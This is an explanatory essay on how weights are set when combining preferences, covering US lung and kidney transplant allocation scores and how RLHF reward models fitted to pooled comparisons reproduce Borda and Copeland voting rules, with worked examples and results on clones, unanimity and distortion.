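The old rules also traded criteria off against each other, but at rates nobody had written down. Stewart and colleagues estimated these rates by fitting a statistical model to 6,466 rankings the rules produced in 2018. In the fitted score, 25 points of medical need were worth the same as being 143 miles closer, and having the donor's exact blood type was worth the same as being 288 miles closer. Distance could change the score by up to 30.9, while medical need could change it by only up to 3.8. The fitted scores reproduced the old rankings fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.93.

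Stewart and colleagues caution that policymakers may not have intended these rates. The model also treats the effect of distance as gradual, although distance had affected priority only between zones, where it overrode every other factor. Still, the network's lung committee could compare the estimates with people's views of what the weights should be. The committee collected those views in a 2020 exercise using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and the kidney committee followed in 2022.

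### Turning comparisons into weights

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, calculates weights from comparisons of two criteria at a time. Participants say which criterion matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

Suppose a participant says that medical urgency is 3 times as important as survival after the transplant and 6 times as important as proximity, and that survival is twice as important as proximity. These answers fill a comparison matrix, in which each entry gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's.

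| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Proximity | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.11 |

Dividing each entry in any column by the column's total gives the weights. The urgency column adds up to 1.5, so the weight for urgency is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The answers are consistent (3 × 2 = 6), so all three columns give the same weights.

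Real answers are usually less consistent. If the participant had said that survival was 4 times as important as proximity, the columns would give different weights, because 3 × 4 is 12, not 6. Saaty's method then finds weights w that satisfy Aw = λw, where A is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue, so multiplying the matrix by the weights gives the same weights scaled up by λ. The result here is 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09. With three criteria, λ is exactly 3 if the answers are consistent and larger if they are not. Here it is 3.05, which is within Saaty's usual tolerance.

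The best-known objection to the method is rank reversal, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated in 1983. Saaty's original version also scales the options' ratings on each criterion to add up to one, so adding an option lowers the scaled ratings of the others. Suppose urgency and survival have equal weight. Patient A is rated 1 for urgency and 3 for survival, and patient B is rated 4 and 1. After scaling, B ranks first by 0.525 to 0.475. If a third patient identical to B joins the list, A ranks first with 0.356, and the other two score 0.322 each.

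The transplant network avoids this problem because it uses the method only to set weights, and rates each patient on a fixed scale. A new patient on the list doesn't change anyone else's points.

Other objections are harder to avoid. The scale stops at 9, so someone who thinks urgency is 5 times as important as survival, and survival 5 times as important as proximity, can't give the consistent answer of 25 when comparing urgency with proximity. The meaning of "more important" is also unclear until we know how urgent the case is and how far away the candidate is. The kidney committee dealt with this by describing patients, such as "a very nearby candidate", instead of abstract criteria. Four days into the exercise, the organisers had to add that the other candidate was very far from the donor and that the kidney would need a very long flight.

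### How much each group's answers count

Combining people's weights raises the same question as combining their votes. Suppose everyone in one group prefers the weights in the table above, while a second group, perhaps the staff who travel to collect organs, prefers 0.2 for urgency, 0.2 for survival and 0.6 for proximity.

| Mix of the two groups | Urgency | Survival | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
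| 90% and 10%, as they happened to take part | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Each group counted equally | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Survival outranks proximity if each participant counts equally, but proximity is well ahead if each group does. Proximity overtakes survival once the second group has more than about 22% of the total weight.

That threshold also depends on how the average is taken. These figures average the weights, but users of the method often average the original answers instead, by multiplying them together and taking a root. The second group then needs about 39% of the influence before proximity overtakes survival. With 30%, proximity ranks above survival if the weights are averaged, but below it if the answers are.

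The kidney exercise had a similar imbalance. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part between January and March 2022. They compared eight kinds of patient, which makes 28 pairs.

| Group | Share of participants | Share if groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 17% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 17% |
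| Patients | 10% | 17% |
| Staff of organ procurement organisations | 8% | 17% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory professionals | 6% | 17% |
| General public and others | 1% | 17% |

Larkin gave the committee both the unweighted results and a version that counted each group equally, and warned that the unweighted results leaned towards the views of hospital professionals. Counting groups equally raises the combined share of patients and the public from about 11% to 33%. But it also gives roughly four members of the public as much influence as 280 hospital professionals, and the professional groups together still have two thirds of the total. Larkin labels this version "population-adjusted", although the groups are not equal in size in any real population. Most participants in the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives, so people still waiting for a kidney had very little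 influence on either version.

The groups' weights varied, but the average of their rankings put medical urgency first and placement efficiency (being near the donor) last. The pooled answers contained no cycle. They ranked urgent patients first and those hardest to match biologically second, followed by children and past organ donors, who were roughly level. The remaining groups were, in order, patients likely to live long with the kidney, those who had waited 10 to 15 years, those whose kidneys had failed after a liver transplant, and those near the donor.

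In many of the written comments, participants indicated that a factor's importance depended on the circumstances. Several thought distance should count for more when a kidney was of lower quality and less likely to survive a long journey, which a single weight on distance can't express.

### From survey answers to a kidney score

According to *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025), the kidney committee then used the survey to choose a first set of weights, including "donor modifiers" that change some weights according to the donor's characteristics. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses transplant data for the government, then simulated the results.

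The committee then started from the outcomes it wanted and asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find weights that would reduce deaths on the waiting list, early failures of transplanted kidneys, and differences in transplant rates by blood type, region, race and sex. It also set limits, such as requiring that children receive at least as many transplants as they already did and that median travel distance rise by no more than a fixed percentage.

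The resulting weights look very different from the survey answers. In all four versions that Temple presents, a patient whose antibodies rule out almost every donor gets 0.400 for being hard to match, while a medically urgent patient gets 0.096 for urgency. If the two were otherwise equal, the hard-to-match patient would come first, although the pooled survey answers put the urgent patient first.

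A sensible explanation is that a patient who matches almost no donors seldom appears on a list, so putting that patient first when a match turns up has little effect on the others, and an urgent patient may be able to take the next kidney. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that weights became "design features" in an optimisation exercise, rather than mainly statements of values.

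This seems a better use of weights than copying them from a survey, because few people can foresee how changing a weight from 0.08 to 0.06 will affect patients on a waiting list. But the committee still made value judgements when it chose which disparities to reduce and how much extra travel to accept, neither of which the survey had covered.

The kidney score is unfinished. In September 2023 the network's board told the committee to add new goals, including fewer unused kidneys, and in January 2025 the committee still hoped to complete its proposal by the end of that year. At the board's November 2025 meeting, according to the OPTN (2025) summary, members discussed what a change to the lung score would mean for "unpausing" work on other organs. Work on the kidney score was therefore still on hold, and the older system of classes remained in use.

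### The lung score's nominal and effective weights

The lung committee got further, comparing simulations in which placement efficiency had 10%, 15% or 20% of the points, and in which urgency counted either the same as survival after the transplant or twice as much. The slides in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) show that an efficiency weight of 10% gave the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions. Lower efficiency weights meant fewer deaths, and changing the weight had a greater effect above 10%.

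The committee settled on 25 points for urgency, 25 for survival after the transplant, 20 for being under 18, 10 for placement efficiency, and 5 each for blood type, antibodies, height and having donated an organ. These are nominal weights, the numbers in the formula. A criterion's effective weight, its actual influence on who comes first, also depends on how much patients' ratings on that criterion differ.

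Urgency and survival have the same nominal weight but work very differently. Let d be the number of days that a patient is expected to live over the next year without a transplant. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the points for urgency were

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24.

A patient who would die at once gets 25 points for urgency, and one who would live out the year gets none. A patient with half a year to live gets only about 4, because the points rise steeply only as death gets close. In data from *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025), the median patient was expected to live 328 days, which earns 0.4 points. Urgency therefore makes little difference between most patients, but it can put someone close to death ahead of nearly everyone.

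Points for survival after transplant rise linearly with the number of days a patient is expected to live in the first five years. The average patient gets about 19 of the 25 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.4. Most of this weight is therefore a bonus that every patient receives, which doesn't affect their order.

### How type O patients lost out

Blood type shows how much harm a gap between nominal and effective weight can do. Patients with type O blood can generally take lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors. Type A patients can take lungs from 86% of donors, type B patients from 62% and type AB patients from all of them. The score included blood type, with a nominal weight of 5, to compensate for these differences.

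The committee converted the share of donors that a patient cannot use, p, into a rating of (100^p − 1)/99. For type O, p is 0.5, so the rating is 0.091 and the patient gets 0.455 of the 5 possible points. A patient would have to be incompatible with every donor to get all 5. The committee had used the same curve for antibodies and height, where some patients are incompatible with nearly every donor, but no blood type rules out nearly that many.

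Type A patients got 0.0455 points, so type O patients had an advantage over them of 0.41 points out of 100. In the urgency formula, that is the difference in points between a patient expected to live 365 days and one expected to live 327 days.

Under the old classes, patients with the donor's exact blood type had generally come before those who were merely compatible, which kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped that rule. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, reports the results of the first three months:

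- Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while they rose for every other blood type.
- Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they were still about half of those waiting.
- The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

Before the launch, the committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because SRTR's 2021 simulations showed transplant rates for type O patients rising under every option. When SRTR staff looked into the discrepancy, they found that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the extra type O transplants it predicted were medically impossible. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* shows that the real allocation system screened blood types correctly. Staff had identified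 the modelling error by July 2023, before the committee designed its remedy.

### A new scale with the same weight

The committee left the weight on blood type at 5 and changed the scale. It divided each type's share of incompatible donors by type O's share, so that type O had a value of 1, and then applied a shallower curve. Under the old curve, the committee would have needed a nominal weight of about 55 out of 100 to give type O patients 5 points.

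| Blood type | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Type O's lead over type A grew from 0.41 to 4.70 points, although the nominal weight did not change. Someone who read only the published weights would have missed both the original mistake and the correction.

According to Swanner, the committee rejected basing type O patients' points on how ill patients were at the time of transplant because those figures would have needed frequent updates. It also rejected a straight-line scale, which would also have given type O patients 5 points but would have raised the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals to an estimated 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen curve. The committee took comments for two weeks, and the new scale took effect on 27 September 2023.

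The change partly worked. Lyden and colleagues compared about 200 days before it with about 200 days after it, adjusting for differences between patients. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%) but was still the lowest of any blood type. It went from 40% to 52% of the rate for type A patients before the change.

Because the number of lungs was limited, the gain for type O patients meant fewer transplants for others. Lyden and colleagues estimate that if the new scale had been in place from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to patients with types A and B. About 4.6 fewer type O patients and 4.8 more of the other patients would have died, leaving total deaths almost unchanged at about 105. The study was observational and this part of it exploratory, so the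 exact numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that the new scale made access fairer without saving more lives overall.

The change also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients. Before it, a patient 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 65% higher than one 160 cm tall. Afterwards the difference was 42%, although the points for height had stayed the same. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one part of a composite score affects the influence of all the others, sometimes in directions that are hard to predict.

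### Five more points for being nearby

By early 2024, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation credited the new score with reducing deaths on the waiting list and improving access for the most urgent patients (ISHLT, 2024). But lungs were travelling further, and more hospitals had to consider each offer. The median distance rose from 193 nautical miles under the old classes to 379 in the last three months before the blood-type change and 417 in the three months after it.

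Working through a long list of distant hospitals takes time, so the local organisations that recover organs sometimes skip patients to reach a hospital that will accept quickly. The network calls this allocation out of sequence. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that the practice had grown since the lung score took effect. About 15% of lungs had been allocated out of sequence in 2024. The board asked the lung committee for changes that would simplify allocation.

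On 17 November, the committee considered three new scales for distance, each with its own weight on placement efficiency, according to the meeting summary from OPTN (2025). The option that did best in the simulations gave efficiency 15% of the points, with those points falling sharply between 400 and 1,000 miles. It shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and cut the number of transplant programmes in the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Transplant rates for type O patients barely changed. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though by less than the margin of error, and transplant rates fell slightly for children and the shortest patients. An SRTR representative noted that the disadvantage to short patients falls mostly on women.

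Committee members had several objections:

- Out-of-sequence allocation had already declined over the previous two months, with no change to the score.
- The board had approved other efficiency measures that were not yet in place.
- Each hospital has an hour to answer at first and then half an hour per patient. The first 20 places could therefore take 11 hours, however close together the hospitals were.

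An SRTR representative also warned that more weight on efficiency might worsen out-of-sequence allocation. It would reduce access for short patients and those with type O blood, and their hospitals would need to compensate.

HRSA's representative replied that skipping patients was arbitrary, had affected about 90% of those on the waiting list, and exposed the network to lawsuits. The agency expected data on the effects of a change within about two months, and the network could then adjust the policy if it was harming a group of patients.

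That reassurance was weak. In the study by Lyden and colleagues, about 14 adults a month died or became too ill for a transplant, or 28 in two months. A 10% increase would add about three cases, but such a count typically varies by about five by chance. SRTR's representative made the same point about rare deaths but didn't give this calculation.

Twelve committee members voted to leave the score alone and keep monitoring. When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine members picked the 15% option and three abstained. On 20 November the board adopted that option as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2. It wanted shorter journeys, fewer programmes at the top of each list and better compliance with the rules. Board members also discussed whether the recent improvement would last or had happened only because the organisations knew they were being watched.

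### Where the five points came from

The published weights show a broader cut than campaigners against the change have described. The campaigners say it took points from patients with biological disadvantages. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* says the board removed points from "categories such as height, level of antibodies and blood type" and moved them to travel efficiency.

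| Criterion | Old weight | New weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival on the waiting list) | 25 | 23.61 | −1.39 |
| Survival after the transplant | 25 | 23.61 | −1.39 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.17 | −0.83 |
| Children and past donors | 25 | 23.61 | −1.39 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | +5.00 |

The board cut every other criterion by the same proportion, about 5.6%. Blood type, antibodies and height together supplied 0.83 of the five points, so the claim is misleading if it means that all or most of the points came from them.

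The new distance scale gives the campaigners a better argument. On the old scale, a patient 1,000 miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away, and on the new scale the difference is 9 points. The nominal weight of distance rose by half, but over that range its effective weight became about seven times as large.

A type O patient's lead over a type A patient fell only from 4.70 to 4.43 points. Previously, that lead outweighed a distance of 1,000 miles, which lowered a patient's score by less than 3 points compared with being next door to the donor. Now it offsets only about half the difference in points between 400 and 1,000 miles. The simulations suggest that this change has little effect on type O patients as a group, presumably because many of them are also near a donor at some point. It could matter a great deal to someone who lives far from most donors and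 is hard to match.

The use of an emergency procedure is hard to justify. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote, which was long enough for the network's usual comment period of at least 45 days. In 2023 the committee corrected the blood-type scale within about five weeks of publishing its proposal, and still took comments first. Swanner notes that the 2023 proposal did not qualify as an emergency action, even though type O patients were already losing transplants.

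In February 2026, patient groups led by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked the network to explain the process and timing. Public comment opened only after the change took effect and ran until 3 July. ISHLT (2026) strongly opposed the change, saying there was not enough evidence for either the policy or the way the board had adopted it. Many individual comments on the page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* repeat a campaign's template with a few personal lines added. They are evidence of organised opposition among people with a direct interest, but not of how common that view is among patients.

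The new weights were temporarily in force when comments closed. Under the board's resolution, they expire twelve months after their effective date unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them. Counting from 7 May 2026, the board has until May 2027 to decide.

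## Learning one reward from pooled comparisons

The transplant network publishes its weights, so patients can dispute them. Developers of language models usually set no weights and let the procedure that fits the reward resolve disagreements. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that the usual procedure follows the Borda count, a voting rule, even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

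### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a model that developers have already trained on text and on examples of good answers. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and say which response they prefer. Developers then fit a reward r, which gives every response a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing one response over another is the logistic function σ of the difference in their scores. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

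L = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points less. In practice a neural network computes the scores.

Developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps π close to π₀ and is weaker when β is larger. The best policy multiplies π₀'s probability of each response y by e^(βr(y)), then rescales the results to add up to one.

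### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

The proof assumes that developers compare every pair equally often, have unlimited data and can give each option any score they like. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The part of the loss that depends on the scores of both y and z is

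−P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)),

and its derivative with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the minimum, these derivatives must add up to zero over all of y's rivals, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z).

The right side is y's actual average win rate multiplied by the number of rivals, and the left side is the fitted model's prediction of that product. The fitted model therefore matches each option's average win rate, though not its result against any particular rival.

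Adding ½ to both sides counts each option as tying with itself. The left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) and the sum runs over every option. Because f is the same for all options and always increases with t, an option with a higher average win rate, which is its Borda count, must have a higher reward.

If one option wins every comparison, the best-fitting scores grow without limit. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order of the options.

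In the traffic example, the average win rates are 0.55 for bus priority, 0.525 for fast traffic and 0.425 for quiet streets. If we set the reward for quiet streets to 0, the fitted rewards are 0.27 for fast traffic and 0.34 for bus priority. Bus priority ranks first, although 65% of people prefer fast traffic to it.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
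| Fast or bus | 65% | 48% |
| Bus or quiet | 75% | 58% |
| Quiet or fast | 60% | 43% |

More data would not improve these predictions. Matching the first column would require score differences of 0.62, 1.10 and 0.41, the log-odds of the three shares. These add up to 2.13, but the differences between fixed scores around a Condorcet cycle always add up to zero.

The drift penalty determines how strongly the software favours bus priority for its small lead. Suppose the starting policy runs each programme a third of the time. With β = 1, the best policy runs bus priority 38% of the time, fast traffic 35% and quiet streets 27%. With β = 10, those shares are 65%, 33% and 2%. With β = 50, bus priority runs 97% of the time.

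### Broad acceptance and strong feelings

There is a reasonable case for using a rule that rewards broad acceptance when a model has to give everyone the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a rule ranks polarising responses below ones that no group strongly objects to.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so a model trained on these answers would lean towards red. The paper describes this result as counter-intuitive because most of the group likes blue best. But red is also a defensible choice, because the other two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last.

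Critics of the Borda count have traditionally complained that it rewards blandness. A more serious problem is that it gives little weight to how much people have at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly helps most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

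If the company had instead collected numerical ratings and fitted the reward by least squares, the scores would have approached the average ratings. This would help the low-income students if their ratings reflected how much the information mattered to them, but the method requires everyone to rate on the same scale.

The same averaging happens when annotators apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. A single reward fitted to all of them has to trade the two off. The researchers instead learn a range of possible scores for each response, so developers can detect a conflict when the range is wide.

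### Keeping only the majority's answer

Developers often ask several annotators about the same pair, keep the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise. If they do this before fitting the reward, the reward follows Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count, ranking options by the share of their majority contests that they win. The proof above still applies, but every win rate is now 1 or 0, so an option's average win rate equals that share.

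In the colour example, blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so it now comes first. Copeland's rule always puts an option first if it beats every other option by a majority, which the Borda count does not guarantee.

In the traffic example, each programme wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward. Training then changes nothing, so the city keeps whatever policy it started with.

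Keeping only the majority's answer also makes a 51% majority look the same as a unanimous one. If the same 51% of annotators agreed on every question, the data would not record any disagreement from the other 49%.

### Adding a second bus programme

Suppose an engineer adds a second bus programme that is practically identical to the first, so that people split evenly between the two. The average win rates against three rivals are now:

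- Fast traffic: (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.567
- Each bus programme: (0.35 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.533
- Quiet streets: (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.367

Fast traffic now wins, though nobody's opinion has changed. It beats the copy of bus priority, while bus priority only ties with its copy. If the options for each comparison are drawn at random, bus priority outscores fast traffic only when quiet streets makes up more than 30% of the draws. Quiet streets was a third of the original list but is only a quarter of the new one.

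Near-copies are common in language-model data, because the responses usually come from a model that gives the same answer in many wordings. The reward can then depend on how often the model repeated an answer. Developers can remove exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to deal with.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space of features, and its weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. They multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses. In the traffic example, this would divide the weight of bus priority between the two copies. If we count each option as tying with itself, the weighted averages are 0.533 for each copy, 0.517 for fast traffic and 0.45 for quiet streets. Bus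 priority leads again, by the same margin as without the copy.

The weighted fit provably changes very little when someone adds a close enough copy of a response, provided that people feel almost the same about responses that are close together. In an experiment with descriptions of Paris, a language model played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the best-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the scores under the weighted fit. The paper presents this only as an illustration, because the categories were made unusually distinct.

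The remedy depends on the choice of features. A programme that gives buses priority only at night is close to the original if the features describe average bus delay, but far from it if they describe noise at 3 a.m. The boundaries of the space also matter, because an odd response far from all the others gets a large weight for representing a large empty region, even if nobody would want a response from there. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must specify which responses count as close, and that choice can decide which response wins.

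### When the reward contradicts everyone

When each option has its own score, the fitted reward ranks X above Y whenever everyone prefers X to Y. This is because X beats Y and does at least as well as Y against every other option, so X has a higher average win rate. But a reward for a language model also has to score responses that were not in the comparison data, so developers calculate it from features of the response using a formula of a fixed form. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward calculated this way can rank Y above X even when everyone prefers X.

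We can adapt their counterexample to the traffic signals. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, traffic speed and roadside greenery. Seven people in ten like both features equally, and the other three dislike speed and don't care about greenery.

| Programme | Speed | Greenery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the programmes A, B, C, and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 70 to 30, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, about 0.58 apart. Moving from B to A adds one unit of speed, so each unit of speed raises the score by 0.58. Moving from C to B adds one unit of speed and one of greenery, but the score still rises by only 0.58. The fitted reward therefore gives greenery no weight, although most people like it and nobody dislikes it.

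Now suppose each programme has a near-copy, so similar to the original that adding the copies hardly changes the fitted weights. C's copy is very slightly slower and greener, and it gains more greenery than it loses speed. Both groups prefer the copy to C, the larger group because it is greener and the smaller group because it is slower. But the reward depends almost entirely on speed, so it ranks the copy below C.

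*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the full theorem, which covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other loss functions. The same failure also violates majority rule. In the example here, a reward with equal weights on speed and greenery would reproduce the majority's entire ranking, but fitting produces a different reward.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the total difference in scores that the fit can assign across comparisons. The limit arises because, when people disagree, a large difference makes the minority's answers look very improbable, which worsens the fit. Most of the available difference goes to comparisons that are common or whose options have very different features, so a comparison between near-copies has little influence.

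A more flexible formula does not necessarily prevent this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if their parameters stay within certain limits. They expect the same of deeper networks but have not proved it. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often a real reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. Large groups are rarely unanimous, so the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

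Hollender and Kraiczy also found conditions that restore unanimity for a weighted sum of features. The comparisons must cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the two options in every comparison must be the same distance apart. Unanimity then holds even for comparisons that nobody has made. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering all directions may require more data. Majority rule can still fail under these conditions, though they doubt that this is a fault. With two groups, strict majority rule would switch from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the balance passed 50%, and a compromise might be better.

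Ge and colleagues proposed an alternative that fills the ranking from the top in order of Copeland score instead of minimising a loss. It places an option only where some weighted sum of features could put it without contradicting a unanimous preference. This works if each person's own ranking comes from such a weighted sum. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They also note that the original proof of the failure contains a wrong value for the fitted weights, which can be corrected.

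Their method adds a separate correction to each option's score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and, where there is no cycle, every majority preference. These corrections exist only for options in the data, so they can't be applied to new responses. A second version therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong without the corrections. On a real dataset of individual annotators' answers, the resulting weighted sum violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley–Terry fit.

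Adding features cannot remove a Condorcet cycle, and may reveal one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the reward's error into a part due to features that fail to distinguish responses and a part due to preferences that no single score can fit. On ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first part shrank and the second grew as the features became more detailed. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This is not a reason to avoid detail altogether, because a reward can in principle ignore extra features, but developers should not expect a larger network to resolve real disagreement.

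### How much average utility the method can lose

In the traffic example, the best option has an average utility of 8.9, about 1.6 times the Borda winner's 5.5. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large this ratio can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had, even if the method has unlimited data.

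They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The precision η describes how reliably people's answers follow their utilities. If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Without a drift penalty, the distortion of RLHF is always higher than D but at most D². At high precision, it is at least about η, roughly twice the best possible.

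| Precision η | Chance of choosing a 1 over a 0 | Best possible distortion (D) | Upper limit for RLHF (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable answers make the guarantee worse because people's mistakes carry information about how strongly they feel, since they make more mistakes when they care less. When everyone answers perfectly, the developer sees only which option each person prefers.

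The proof that no method can beat D uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal which option is best. With η = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value that option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses its favourite and the large group chooses against it slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits 50/50, even though the small group's favourite has an average utility about 2.5 times that of any other option.

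A drift penalty can make RLHF much worse. Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers, and its starting model gives the first two equally often and the third hardly ever. The penalty then limits training to choosing between the first two, but nearly all the comparisons in the data involve the third. With η = 10, let most people value the first answer at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, while 3 people in 10,000 value the second at 1 and the others at 0.

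Neither of the first two answers often beats the third. The second beats it slightly more often than the first does, because the second's few supporters choose it reliably. The second answer therefore gets a higher reward than the first, and the model learns to give it, although the first answer's average utility is more than 300 times as high.

In cases like this, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η, and it has no upper limit if developers do not draw the two options in each comparison independently. The example is deliberately extreme, since the third answer has to appear about 22,000 times as often in the data as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how large the distortion can get when the options come from the starting model itself, which is closer to good practice. Nash learning from human feedback, a different training method, achieves the best possible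 distortion with or without a drift limit.

The results also apply to public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking may be very sensitive to which pairs it shows, and that the top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

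### Answering as a random annotator would

Distortion measures the loss to the population as a whole, while Wojtowicz and colleagues describe how pooled training affects each person. Under their assumptions, each person gets the same expected utility from the trained model as from a much simpler procedure, which picks one of a query's annotators at random and gives the response that annotator would choose.

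The traffic figures show how this works. Suppose the software repeatedly has to choose between two of the three programmes, with each pair equally common, and picks according to the fitted model's predictions. It would choose fast traffic over bus priority 48% of the time, while a random citizen would do so 65% of the time. The probabilities differ for the other two pairs as well, but the differences cancel out in everyone's average utility:

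| Group | Fitted model | Random citizen | Always the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Bus riders | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Residents | 12.7 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

This follows from the main equation in the Borda proof, which shows that the fit reproduces how often each option wins overall. A person's average utility here depends only on how often the software picks each option. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit also reproduces the average features of the chosen responses. If people's utilities are also weighted sums of those features, nobody's average utility changes.

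The result holds only if people's utilities depend on the features the model uses, queries are as common in use as they were in training, and the model chooses with the fitted probabilities. If the software instead always picks the programme with the higher reward, the residents' average falls from 12.7 to 4.0, as the last column shows. Training with a weak drift penalty pushes a model towards always picking the higher reward.

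Where the equivalence holds, a group's influence depends on its share of the answers. If drivers gave 60% of the answers, the software would act as a driver would want 60% of the time, regardless of drivers' share of the population. Developers set these shares when they recruit annotators, even if they don't think of them as weights.

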